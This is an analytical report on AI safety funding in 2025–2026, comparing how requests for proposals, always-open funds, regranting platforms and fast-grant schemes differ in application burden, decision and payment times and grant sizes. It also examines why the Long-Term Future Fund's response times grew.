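# Application burden, decision speed and grant size in AI safety funding

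## What are the four ways of giving AI safety grants, and how are speed and burden measured?

AI safety grants pay for research, training and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of the money comes from a small number of wealthy donors and the foundations that advise them, with some from governments and AI companies. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by the grantmaking platform Manifund, lists thirteen main funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total, though that figure also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. Much of the total is given without an application, because the largest funders mostly look for grantees themselves. Applicants usually encounter one of four ways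 of giving grants.

In a request for proposals (RFP), a funder describes the work it wants and invites matching projects, usually by a deadline. Many RFPs have two steps: a short expression of interest (EOI), then a full proposal from shortlisted applicants. Astralis Foundation set aside around $10 million for its RFP *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safer. It planned to make most grants between $100,000 and $2 million, and the call closed on 23 October 2026. A larger RFP, the Alignment Project, has £27 million from the UK government's AI Security Institute and its partners for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend.

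An always-open fund takes applications at any time, on any topic within its scope, and decides on them one by one. The Transformative AI Fund works this way. EA Funds, a grantmaking programme of the charity Centre for Effective Altruism, launched it in August 2026 to replace the older Long-Term Future Fund, and expects most of the new fund's grants to be below $150,000. Manifund's table lists the new fund at $4 million for 2026, but about $2.8 million of that is the old fund's remaining money for people who had already applied. The new fund started with roughly $1 million.

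Regranting and recommender platforms rely on the judgement of chosen individuals. A regrantor gets a budget from a donor and decides which grants to make. Manifund runs a regranting platform and is on course to move about $8 million in 2026. A recommender reads and ranks the applications in a funding round, and donors decide whose ranking to follow. Oliver Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, announced a recommender platform that uses software to combine the rankings and split the cost when several donors want to fund the same project. Manifund puts that platform's first round at about $45 million.

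A fast-grant scheme has a very short form, decides within days or a few weeks, and usually gives small sums. BlueDot, which began as a training organisation, offers *Rapid Grants* of up to $20,000 for work on AI safety or biosecurity. The form takes about 15 minutes and a decision about five days. BlueDot also makes larger grants to people moving into the field full-time, and Manifund estimates that the two kinds of grant will total about $11 million in 2026.

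### From a ready plan to a final report

A small nonprofit outside the United States with a research plan may have to wait for a suitable call to open before it can apply. The time an application takes then varies widely between funders. Astralis estimated that its initial form would take under an hour for anyone with a project in mind. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes a process in which a staff member investigates the project over one to three months and the grantee spends around 20 hours answering questions.

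The next step is screening, a first read that removes weak or out-of-scope proposals, followed by the decision. The AI Security Institute (2025) opened a fund in March 2025 and stated how long each step would take: two to four weeks to shortlist the expressions of interest, typically two weeks for applicants to complete a full proposal with help from a member of the institute, and up to four more weeks to decide. An applicant on that schedule would hear within eight to ten weeks.

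After approving a grant, the funder still has to do its due diligence, meaning the legal, financial and identity checks that come before payment. For an American charity, this can be as simple as looking it up in the tax authority's database. The process is harder for our nonprofit abroad. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, the funder must usually either establish that the group is equivalent to a US public charity or take on a legal duty to track how the group spends the grant. Either process commonly takes 45 to 90 days, though some groups already hold a certificate of equivalence that Coefficient can buy. Staff also check the group's leaders against sanctions lists. Then the parties sign a contract, and the funder pays into an account that must be in the grantee's legal name.

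Coefficient reports that in 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for individuals and for US nonprofits other than universities, 40 days for nonprofits outside the US, 50 days for US universities and 76 days for non-US universities.

The final stage is reporting. BlueDot wants a short report within 60 days of the end of the work. Coefficient asks for no formal report by default, though the law often requires one from individuals and foreign groups. Coefficient's staff also commonly check in about every six months.

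This report measures speed in two ways. *Time to decision* runs from when the applicant submits to when the funder says yes or no. *Time to money* runs from when the applicant is ready to apply to when the funds arrive. Funders mostly advertise time to decision, but time to money matters more to someone without savings. Applicants can't always start work as soon as they are approved and charge it to the grant later. Coefficient, for example, does not cover expenses from before the grant's effective date, which by default is the day the last party signs.

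The wait between decision and payment can be long. When EA Funds paused its grantmaking for June and July 2025, applicants who got a positive recommendation by 1 June had to finish due diligence by 10 June or wait for payment until processing resumed in August. Even without a pause, if a scheme decided in five days, which is BlueDot's average, and then took 22 days to pay, which is Coefficient's median for individuals, the money would arrive after 27 days.

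### The wait for the next round

Where a funder works in rounds, simple arithmetic gives the average wait. Let C be the length of the cycle, from one deadline to the next, and L the lag between a deadline and its decisions. Someone who becomes ready just after a deadline waits the whole of C for the next one, and someone who becomes ready the day before waits almost nothing. If people become ready evenly through the cycle, the average wait for a deadline is C/2. Everyone then waits a further L, so:

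**average wait for a decision = C/2 + L**

With L at two months, the formula gives:

| Rounds | Average wait for the deadline | Average wait for a decision | Shortest and longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 months | 8 months | 2 to 14 months |
| Quarterly | 1.5 months | 3.5 months | 2 to 5 months |
| Monthly | 0.5 months | 2.5 months | 2 to 3 months |

Moving from yearly to quarterly rounds saves the average applicant four and a half months. Moving from quarterly to monthly rounds saves only one more month, and adding more deadlines after that saves at most two weeks. To save more than that, a funder that already runs monthly rounds has to shorten L. An always-open fund has no deadlines to wait for, so C is zero and the average wait is L.

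The quarterly row is close to real practice. Lightcone Commons launched with a plan for rounds every three months and answers two months after each deadline. An application submitted by 22 August 2026 would get an answer around 22 October, but one submitted a day late would wait five months, until around 22 January 2027. Habryka expected the money to follow within another month. Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on emerging technologies, also had quarterly deadlines for its *Secure AI Grant* and aimed to decide within eight weeks of each. Counting from the day they were ready to apply, applicants would have waited up to fourteen and a half weeks on average.

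The formula also helps check whether funders can meet their targets. Lightcone Commons now wants to run monthly rounds, and Manifund reports that Habryka hopes to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. With monthly rounds, applicants would wait about two weeks on average just for the deadline. Recommenders would then have less than a week to read applications, unless many applicants get their answer outside the rounds.

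The assumption that applicants become ready at an even rate probably doesn't hold, since many finish an application because the deadline is near. Their measured wait is short, even if they would have applied months earlier to a fund that was open. A one-off RFP has no C, so someone who becomes ready the day after it closes may never see another like it.

### Targets, medians and means

A funder can describe its speed with three quite different numbers. A target is what it intends. A median is the middle case, with half the applicants waiting less and half waiting more. A mean is the total waiting time divided by the number of applicants, and one very slow case can drag it a long way. Here is an invented fund that has made five grants and has a target of 28 days:

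| Grant | Size | Days to decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000 | 10 |
| B | $6,000 | 14 |
| C | $10,000 | 21 |
| D | $30,000 | 35 |
| E | $450,000 | 170 |

The fund's median wait is 21 days, its mean wait is 50 days and its target is 28 days. All three figures are accurate, but each would give a reader a different impression of the fund's speed. A reader also couldn't tell from them that the fund missed its target for two grants out of five.

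The mean also depends on when it is calculated. If the fund had calculated it while grant E was still under review, and had left out undecided cases, it would have got 20 days. An early mean leaves out slow decisions, so a new scheme can look faster than it will turn out to be.

Grant sizes are even more skewed. The mean grant in the table is $100,000, but the median is $10,000, and no grant is close to the mean. An applicant who asked for $100,000 because it was the average would have misjudged what this fund usually gives.

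Mean grant size can be similarly misleading in real data. BlueDot's *Grants* gives running totals for four programmes that add up to about $11.9 million and 1,473 grants, a mean of roughly $8,100. But 92% of those are Rapid Grants, which average about $3,200, while the other programmes' grants average about $67,000, so few applicants should expect $8,100. Manifund's figures for Coefficient Giving in 2025 imply a mean of about $1.8 million, but that funder's grants range from $12,000 to $160 million.

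### Counting hours

Application burden is harder to measure than speed because the work is spread across many people, few of whom record their hours. Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Grant Processes*, which presents feedback from the British foundation's grantees, uses one existing measure of burden, the median number of pounds awarded per hour that grantees spend on the funder's requirements, from the first form to the last report.

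That measure leaves out the time spent by unsuccessful applicants. Suppose the winner of a $50,000 grant spends 20 hours on it, which works out to $2,500 per hour. If nine unsuccessful applicants each spent ten hours on the same competition, the total is 110 hours, or about $450 per hour. The success rate (grants awarded divided by applications received) therefore affects the burden at least as much as the length of the form does.

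Funders' own estimates of how many hours grantees spend are rough. Open Philanthropy used to estimate that a typical investigation took 2 to 10 hours of the grantee's time. Now renamed Coefficient, it estimates around 20. The process may have become more demanding, or the earlier estimate may have been too low.

### How good the data are

Most of the speeds that funders publish are their own targets, such as Astralis's promise of a final decision within eight weeks and the figures from Foresight and the AI Security Institute. BlueDot publishes a measured running average but doesn't say what period it covers. Coefficient's payment medians are the most careful numbers available, but it isn't quite clear when the measured period starts. The column heading says "formal approval", but the text above it refers to stage 3, which in the current five-stage process is the conditional approval that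 comes before formal approval. Most likely, the reference to stage 3 is left over from an older description of a four-stage process, in which stage 3 was formal approval.

In its August 2026 launch post for the Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds declined to give response times "before we can stand behind them" and promised figures in quarterly reports, the first due before the end of the year. By November the fund's stated response time was six to eight weeks, according to Manifund, but its application form warned that answers were taking longer than usual.

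Outsiders can sometimes tell when a funder has missed its target decision date, but not reliably, because applicants may hear well before the public does. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds academic research, was due to decide two of its AI safety calls in summer 2026 and had announced no winners by 1 November. Lightcone Commons had also published no results by 1 November, a week after they were due, but one grantee had already announced its award.

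The fullest source for budgets is Manifund's Bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, which describes its numbers as "often best guesses based on public info". It counts some money twice. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund's last $2.8 million is in the Transformative AI Fund's row, but most of it was to be granted through the Lightcone Commons round, which has its own row. The estimates also change quickly. In July, the first version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) put the Lightcone round at around $20 million, less than half the November figure. Its compiler admitted to having known little about the funding landscape before starting.

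Manifund is also one of the funders in its own table, and at least one other fund listed there makes grants through its platform. Manifund's *Find funding fast* calls quick funding a core tenet and recommends other funders for being quick. None of this makes the Bulletin's figures wrong, and the footnotes show enough of the working for a reader to redo many of the estimates. Sometimes a funder's own count changes. On 1 November, Manifund recorded 95 career transition grants, worth $5.65 million, from BlueDot's website; a later version of BlueDot's page lists 84, worth $5.3 million.

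## What do requests for proposals demand, and how long do they take?

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months, with substantially more available if enough good proposals came in. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) describes 21 research areas, from tests of whether a model can hide dangerous abilities to theoretical work on why models generalise well or badly. The funder starred its favourite areas and put a dagger beside three where it would set a high bar, so applicants could judge their chances before writing anything.

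Applicants to Open Philanthropy started with a 300-word expression of interest (EOI), and those with several projects could send several. Staff read EOIs as they arrived instead of waiting for the 15 April deadline, and aimed to answer each one within two weeks. They invited the stronger applicants to send their research plans, timeline, budget and organisational details. For a small grant, these and a short video call would probably be enough for a decision. For a larger one, staff wanted to talk through their biggest doubts first. Open Philanthropy hoped to decide within roughly two months of the application, and would pay only after legal due diligence.

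Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. The smallest requests were often for research expenses, such as access to commercial AI models, and the funder expected to process some of those faster. Applicants to the same call who wanted to start a new research organisation faced more due diligence and a higher bar.

### What came of the 2025 call

According to the later text of Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), staff had told some applicants to revise and resubmit their EOIs, so the form stayed open after the deadline, until 15 July. Other people could still apply late, but faced a high bar. Replies would be slower than normal because most staff had moved on to later stages of the project.

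The starting point for the two-month target also changed. In the first version, the two months ran from "your application", and in the later one they ran from the full proposal. An applicant who heard back on day 14 and spent two weeks writing the proposal could expect a decision around day 60 under the first wording and around day 90 under the second. The funder may have meant the full proposal all along, but applicants who relied on the original wording would have expected a decision about a month too early.

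Coefficient appears never to have published how many EOIs it received, how many projects it funded or how long applicants waited, so outsiders can't calculate the call's success rate or tell how often staff met their targets. The nearest figures are for the technical team as a whole. In Coefficient Giving's late-2025 job notice, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), the team reported $40 million of grants in 2024 and expected more than $130 million in 2025. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from a research training programme that places fellows with the team, puts the 2025 total above $150 million. These totals include support for established organisations such as Redwood Research, so they don't show whether grants from the call went well past $40 million.

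On 5 September 2025, TDAI (2025), a data analytics institute at Ohio State University, reported that the computer scientist Huan Sun had won two grants from the call. That was 143 days after the April deadline, but approval may have come earlier, since a university may wait for the contract or the money before announcing a grant. Coefficient's median time from approval to payment for US universities in 2024 was 50 days. If Sun's grants took that long, and TDAI reported them when the money arrived, approval came about 93 days after the deadline. That would be close to schedule for someone who sent an EOI on the last day. Sun may have applied weeks earlier, or during the extension, and two grants to one researcher are weak evidence of how long other applicants waited.

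There is better evidence that a shortage of staff held the team back. It had three grantmakers in late 2025, and the Coefficient Giving job notice says they had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. The team hoped to reopen the call once it had more staff, and perhaps keep it open permanently, but a year later it hadn't done so. Apart from a new call for founders, the only open Coefficient calls that Manifund listed on 1 November 2026 were for training programmes, events and similar work to build up the field, with decisions promised within three months.

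### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute has published much more about its Alignment Project, including the plan and the results. For the first stage, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows up to 500 words on the problem and proposed solution, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. The total of 1,200 words is four times the length of Open Philanthropy's EOI. Applicants also had to give their organisation's registration number, name its regulator or research funding agency, and list their five most relevant research outputs.

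Institute staff and their partners then judged each EOI on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and whether the team could carry out the work. Each shortlisted applicant spent four weeks working with a "research sponsor" on a full proposal and a detailed budget. The sponsors did not vote on the finished proposals. A separate panel assessed them, and each organisation funding the project could also score them by its own criteria.

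The table sets the planned dates beside the date of the public announcement. The ranges in the last row cover the whole of February.

| Step | Date | Days from opening | Days from EOI deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications open | 30 July 2025 | 0 | |
| EOI deadline | 10 September 2025 | 42 | 0 |
| Planned answers to EOIs | 17 September 2025 | 49 | 7 |
| Planned deadline for full proposals | 15 October 2025 | 77 | 35 |
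| Planned decisions | 5 to 19 November 2025 | 98 to 112 | 56 to 70 |
| Public announcement | February 2026 | 186 to 213 | 144 to 171 |

The announcement came between ten and fourteen weeks after the last planned decision date. The winners must have heard by then, at most about five and a half months after the deadline. The decisions may still have been on time, because the institute may have told applicants privately in November and spent the winter on contracts.

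There are good reasons to suspect the schedule slipped, though. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The plan left one week between the EOI deadline and the answers, so unless staff had read many of the EOIs before the deadline, they would have had to read more than 110 a day, including the weekend. The budget also grew from £15 million at launch to £27 million by February, after OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined. Agreeing who pays for what among more than a dozen partners could easily take some weeks.

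From those 800 or more applications, the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%. Most applicants were eliminated at the first stage, where only about one in eight of the 1,200-word EOIs led to an invitation. Nearly six in ten of the invited proposals won a grant.

It's less clear how much the winners received. In February the UK AI Security Institute described £27 million as the funding available. *The Alignment Project*, the project's website, later reported that over £27 million had been awarded to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. If that's right, the average grant was around £450,000.

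Under the UK AI Security Institute's terms, successful applicants had two weeks to sign the funding agreement and would ideally start work within another two. The institute then paid monthly in arrears, once the grantee had reported on its milestones, and paid in advance only in exceptional cases. If everything had gone to plan, a team that sent its EOI on the final day would have received its first payment about four months later, after covering its own costs for the first month of work.

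In February the institute said applications for a second round would open in the summer. It now says on its website that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. Any researcher who had spent the spring preparing for the second round could not enter it.

### The same institute's faster-looking fund

The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offers smaller grants, of £50,000 to £200,000, on an eight-to-ten-week schedule. The Alignment Project's planned stages take just as long, counting from the EOI deadline. For the Challenge Fund, however, the institute gave itself longer to screen EOIs and gave applicants less time to write the full proposal.

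The main difference is that for the Challenge Fund, the institute counts decision time from the day each applicant submits, while for the Alignment Project it counted from a common deadline. A team that applied to the Alignment Project on opening day would therefore have waited 14 to 16 weeks for a decision even if the institute had kept to its plan. Applicants who are ready early gain nothing from a fixed deadline unless they use the extra weeks to improve their proposal.

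The Challenge Fund figures are also plans, so comparing them with the Alignment Project's actual announcement date can't show that the smaller fund was quicker.

### Calls that slipped or changed

Schmidt Sciences closed three AI safety calls in 2026: one on the science of trustworthy AI on 17 May, one on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) on 26 May, and one on the safety of many AI systems interacting on 9 August. Decisions on the first two, the calls mentioned earlier, were due in summer but had not appeared by 1 November, 168 days after the trustworthy AI deadline. Manifund found no awards from the third call by then either, but Schmidt had until the end of autumn to decide it.

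Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and as of November Schmidt's website listed no successor. His departure may have caused some of the delay, though applicants may already have heard back privately. Schmidt has not published an award date for an earlier group of 21 projects either. Manifund could date those awards only from news items that the University of Texas at Austin and Stanford published in March 2026.

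The AI Safety Fund, which several AI companies set up through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, seems to have taken even longer. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients of more than $5 million, from calls the fund had issued late the year before. Manifund dates the fund's most recent awards to December 2025. If these are the same awards, about a year passed between the calls and the announcement. In the meantime, the fund's first manager, the nonprofit Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the work.

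In its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, Coefficient Giving planned to give $8 million to $10 million to proposals that arrived by 6 February 2026. It aimed to respond within six to eight weeks, which meant between 20 March and 3 April for someone who applied on the last day. On 25 February, 19 days after the deadline, Coefficient announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It wrote to all the applicants and continued evaluating their proposals, but expected to fund fewer projects than planned. Coefficient's notice on the call has no later update, so the number of grants remains unknown.

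The applicants had written their proposals for one budget and were now competing for a smaller one, though Coefficient seems to have handled the change openly. Eight weeks is not a long review for this field, but the longer a funder takes to decide after the deadline, the more time it has to change its mind about the subject.

A call can also end because it uses up staff time. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, Coefficient Giving said it hoped to keep the form open indefinitely. It suggested spending no more than an hour on the expression of interest and aimed to answer within three weeks, with most people hearing within one. The full form would take two to six hours, and staff would say within another three weeks whether they would investigate. The investigation had no stated time limit. If it took one to three months, as Coefficient says its grants generally do, and both answers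 took the full three weeks, an applicant would wait 10 to 19 weeks, not counting the time spent writing.

Coefficient closed that call on 25 January 2026. It was pleased with the applications it had funded and would have liked to keep the call open, but had to close it to free more staff to find and fill gaps in the field. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its grantmakers, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that many of the gaps that worried the team had attracted no good applications. Filling them by finding a founder and helping to set up a new organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than answering proposals, he wrote.

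### From £50,000 to $200 million

The calls differ even more in grant size than in speed:

| Call | Usual grant | Length of project |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 | |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | |
| Schmidt and partners, multi-agent safety | up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million | 1 to 2 years |
| Coefficient, forecasting and reasoning | $100,000 to $1 million | 6 months to 2 years |
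| AI Forge, second cycle | about $1.5 million | 1 year |
| Coefficient, governance (first grant) | $200,000 to $2 million a year | 1 to 2 years |
| Schmidt, science of trustworthy AI | up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above | 1 to 3 years |
| Coefficient, technical research | $50,000 to $5 million | 6 months to 2 years for a single project |
| Project Tailwind | $200,000 to $200 million and above | |

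The figures for Schmidt's trustworthy AI call come from a third-party listing, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, whose text is AI-generated. Schmidt has taken down the original.

Most of these calls have a usual minimum of at least £50,000 or $50,000, while BlueDot's Rapid Grants have a maximum of $20,000. Coefficient Giving said in the governance call that projects needing less than $200,000 a year should ideally go to other funders, though people those funders had turned down could still apply.

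AI Forge is a joint programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and the US National Science Foundation. It funds university-led work on interpreting AI systems, controlling them and making them reliable. For its second cycle, it asked US universities for abstracts by 6 November 2026. Awards are about $1.5 million for a single year, which is unusual. Coefficient could pay more under its technical call, but typically expected projects to last between six months and two years. An AI Forge award would support a sizeable team, but a university that had to recruit the whole team could lose much of the year doing so.

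Coefficient launched Project Tailwind on 9 September 2026 for people who want to start AI safety organisations. It offers three levels of funding: $200,000 to $2 million to get started, $2 million to $20 million for the next step, and $20 million to more than $200 million for organisations ready to grow. As in any RFP, Coefficient published a list of the initiatives it wants, but it set no deadline. According to Manifund, Coefficient automatically filters out submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or that look AI-generated, and it may stop taking submissions if too many arrive.

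### Why funders use calls for large grants

A funder that sees all its applications together can rank them and fund the best until the money runs out, while one that decides on them one at a time has to guess whether better ones will come later. A wrong guess matters more when grants are large. A mistaken £1 million award from the Alignment Project would have used up the money for two average projects, but a mistaken award of a few thousand pounds would hardly have affected other applicants' chances.

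RFPs differ in how much they compare applications with each other. The Alignment Project had a limited budget and a common deadline, so it could compare all its applications. Open Philanthropy read its EOIs as they came in. In the governance call, Coefficient had no set number of grants and intended to fund, or recommend to other donors, every proposal that met its bar. That makes sense for a funder with more money than staff time, because funding one good project doesn't prevent it from funding another. Such calls lose most of the benefit of comparison, but early applicants don't have to wait for a deadline.

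A call on a defined subject also lets the funder match proposals with people who can judge them. This is harder for a fund that might get both mathematics proposals and plans for policy conferences. A reviewer's expertise can make a large difference. When Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on Coefficient's technical team, wrote about the job in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), a colleague replied that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague didn't know those areas nearly as well.

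Relying on specialists tends to skew the call towards what they know. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 21 areas leaned towards subjects familiar to its evaluators and were not a list of the most important ones. Another commenter on Mendel's post, who had previously criticised Coefficient, argued that most of its grantmakers lacked a detailed picture of the hardest parts of alignment and so mostly didn't fund the work that people with such a picture would choose. The list of areas gives this complaint some support, since two of the three subjects with a dagger were conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people. The high bar for those subjects meant worse odds for applicants from the start, though it may have had other reasons, such as the difficulty of telling good conceptual work from bad.

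The two-stage form makes careful review practical for both the funder and the applicants. The AI Security Institute could give each of 101 teams a sponsor for four weeks, which it could hardly have done for 800. Several days of an expert's time on each proposal costs little compared with grants averaging £450,000. The same attention would make no sense for BlueDot's Rapid Grants, which average around $3,000, because the review could easily cost more than the grant.

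The conversations between the stages can also change what an applicant asks for. Mendel spends most of the working week trying to get better proposals, by writing calls, pitching ideas to researchers and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. In the post's main example, Jason Gross asked for $10,000 to pay for computing on one experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try something bigger, and they later founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically checking that software does what it should. A funder that only approved or rejected the original request would have spent at most $10,000. But Mendel was recruiting for the team and so picked a success, and we don't hear about applicants who were talked into plans that were too big for them.

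A large grant does not have to take months. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes how the funder approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute, 12 days after their first conversation. Coefficient also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. It does not mention a request for proposals in connection with either grant. It had shortened its investigations and cut the number of approvals, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator.

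Tsimerman, however, has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and Coefficient didn't have to choose that plan from 800 proposals. Most people who answer a call are strangers to the funder, which spends much of the time finding out which of them could use a large grant well. A funder could decide faster by skipping the call and giving only to people it already knows or has heard of, but it would probably have missed many of the 466 institutions that applied to the Alignment Project.

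## How do always-open funds work, and why do they slow down?

Always-open funds exist largely for projects that fit no funder's list of wanted work and for people who need, say, $20,000 when no call for applications is open. The best-known one in AI safety was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which by EA Funds' count made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, totalling just under $35 million. It began with funding rounds, switched to taking applications at any time, tried rounds again in 2025, and closed in August 2026.

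### From three rounds a year to any day

In 2020 the LTFF had a handful of part-time managers and held three rounds. It received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. Early the next year, EA Funds published the dates of the coming rounds in *Apply to EA Funds now*, with each decision due 26 days after the deadline. Deadlines were about four months apart, so an applicant would have waited around 12 weeks on average between being ready to apply and getting an answer.

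EA Funds dropped that calendar in June 2021 and let people apply on any day. It aimed to evaluate most applications within 21 days and all within 42, and to answer urgent ones perhaps within a few days. Due diligence would then take about a week. Because EA Funds paid in monthly batches, the money typically arrived three and a half weeks after the decision. If everything went to plan, most successful applicants could expect their money about six or seven weeks after applying.

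Asya Bergal, who had become the fund's chair that February, pushed for the change. She later guessed that it had made the fund much more useful by bringing in projects that no other funder was open to. One reader of the announcement, who had received LTFF money, knew of people who would have applied but found no round open, and who did something they thought less valuable instead.

Under the new system, one manager took charge of each application, questioned the applicant where necessary and checked references. For most applications, the only other reader was the chair. Managers had no batch of rival proposals to rank, so they gave each application a numerical rating and funded those above a minimum, which they called the bar. The bar could change from month to month, and it rose at the end of 2022, when the field had less money. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated that 28% of the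 grants made earlier that year would have fallen below the new bar. A middling project therefore had a better chance of funding in March than in December, though applicants had no way of knowing that.

### Five times as many applications

Applications rose quickly after the switch:

| Period | Applications per month |
|---|---|
| 2020 (three rounds) | 18 |
| Second half of 2021 | 35 |
| 2022 | 69 |
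| Early 2023 | 90 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 75 |

In the year to March 2023 the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Applications had roughly quadrupled since 2020, but grants had grown nearly eightfold because the success rate rose from 16% to 30%. The managers' workload probably grew faster than the number of applications, since a grant needs references, due diligence and a contract, while a weak proposal needs only a short reply. About a quarter of applications between January 2022 and April 2023 were weak enough for managers to reject on a first read.

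The median reply over those 16 months took 29 days. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, though Bergal warned that this figure was very unstable. The two numbers cover different periods, but a gap that wide suggests a minority of applicants waited for months. Bergal acknowledged that the fund could not reliably answer urgent applications in time and had taken a very long time over a small number of others.

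Even a mean of 54 days is shorter than the 12 weeks that the old calendar implied for someone who became ready to apply between deadlines. A 29-day median is also shorter than the eight to ten weeks that the UK's AI Security Institute planned for its Challenge Fund. The LTFF's main problem was that its decision times were unpredictable. Applicants to a round know when they will hear, and can plan a job search or a lease around that date. The LTFF had a target of 21 days, but applicants still waiting on day 60 couldn't tell whether they would hear that week or months later.

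### What Bergal thought had gone wrong

When Bergal announced in 2023 that the fund would need a new chair, she described how it was staffed. Fund managers usually worked on it for 3 to 10 hours a week on top of their main jobs, and their hours seemed to be falling. EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee. Nobody formally managed the fund managers, so nobody could count on them, or on Bergal, to work regular hours or keep track of deadlines.

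In mid-2023 the fund had nine managers, five of them temporary guests. If each worked 3 to 10 hours a week, the fund had 27 to 90 hours a week for about 21 new applications, or one to four hours each. That time had to cover the first read, questions to the applicant, references, the second opinion and any discussion.

Rolling applications made the arrangement harder to sustain. A part-time manager can set aside two weeks for a funding round and then do no work on the fund for three months. With rolling applications, they have to find a few hours every week and keep track of a different deadline for each applicant. Discussion also suffered, and Bergal thought the fund had turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

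The chair, Bergal, became a bottleneck. Bergal assigned the applications, tracked the deadlines and gave the second opinion on most decisions. Turnover among managers was high, and new managers needed far more of the chair's time per application than experienced ones, so hiring slowed the fund down at first.

The November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had become major donors to AI safety, made all of this worse. When their money disappeared, more people turned to the LTFF. Decisions also became harder because rejected applicants had fewer other places to apply and money was scarcer. At least one fund manager was overwhelmed by work on the aftermath.

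To free time for applications, Bergal had already stopped requiring detailed public write-ups of grants, so donors had less information about what the fund was doing.

### How a small shortfall becomes a long queue

A simple rule connects a fund's speed to the size of its backlog. As long as applications arrive and leave at about the same rate:

**open applications = arrivals per month × average wait in months**

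With 90 applications a month and a mean wait of 54 days (about 1.8 months), the LTFF would have had around 160 applications open at any time. The calculation requires the mean, and using the 29-day median instead would give only about 86. The estimate is rough because the 54 days cover the fund's whole history, while the 90 applications a month cover only early 2023. EA Funds later reported more than 100 open LTFF applications.

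The rule describes a fund that is keeping up. As an illustration of one that isn't, suppose a fund starts with 160 open applications, receives 90 a month and decides 80, always taking the oldest first:

| Months later | Open applications | Wait for someone applying now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 2 months |
| 6 | 220 | 2.75 months |
| 12 | 280 | 3.5 months |
| 24 | 400 | 5 months |

This fund's managers don't slow down, but they decide only eight applications for every nine that arrive. The shortfall may seem small in any given month, yet the wait more than doubles in two years. Catching up also takes more work than keeping up would have. To get from 280 open applications back to 160 within six months, the managers would have to decide 110 a month, almost 40% more than they decide now.

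A real backlog wouldn't grow so steadily. Some applicants would give up or find money elsewhere, and managers might start rejecting more proposals on a first read. But a backlog probably also adds work, because applicants write to ask what is happening and their plans and budgets go out of date.

Real managers don't take the oldest application first, either. Bergal was pushing the fund to prioritize applications that looked especially promising at a glance, which is sensible when time is short but makes everyone else wait longer. If the overall mean is 54 days and half of the applicants hear after an average of 20, the other half wait an average of 88. The fund could then report a respectable median while many of its applicants waited about three months.

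An always-open fund can run short of money as well as staff time. By July 2023 the LTFF had about $993,000 in reserve, and it had been spending around $1 million a month that spring. According to Bergal and colleagues, it put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar on hold until it could raise more. More staff would not have helped those applicants, because the managers had already judged their projects worth funding. A fund that works in rounds can set its budget before it chooses grantees, but a fund that promises to decide at any time must always have money available.

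### The remedies on offer

Bergal suggested several fixes. The fund could hire more managers. It could hire a full-time chair, or let several senior managers give second opinions so that applications didn't all have to go through one person. More drastically, it could go back to rounds, or split into regrantors who would each decide alone.

A fund would make more decisions per month if it had more managers, a full-time chair, or independent regrantors, who decide without a second reader. Going back to rounds wouldn't add working hours, but it would let part-time people concentrate the hours they have and replace dozens of private deadlines with a single public one.

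Bergal chose to work on hiring and left any restructuring to the next chair. The fund had long struggled to recruit, especially in technical alignment, because good candidates preferred to do their own research. Bergal partly agreed with them and so, by Bergal's own account, wasn't very good at persuading them to join. A former fund manager suggested looking instead for people with more time and less expertise.

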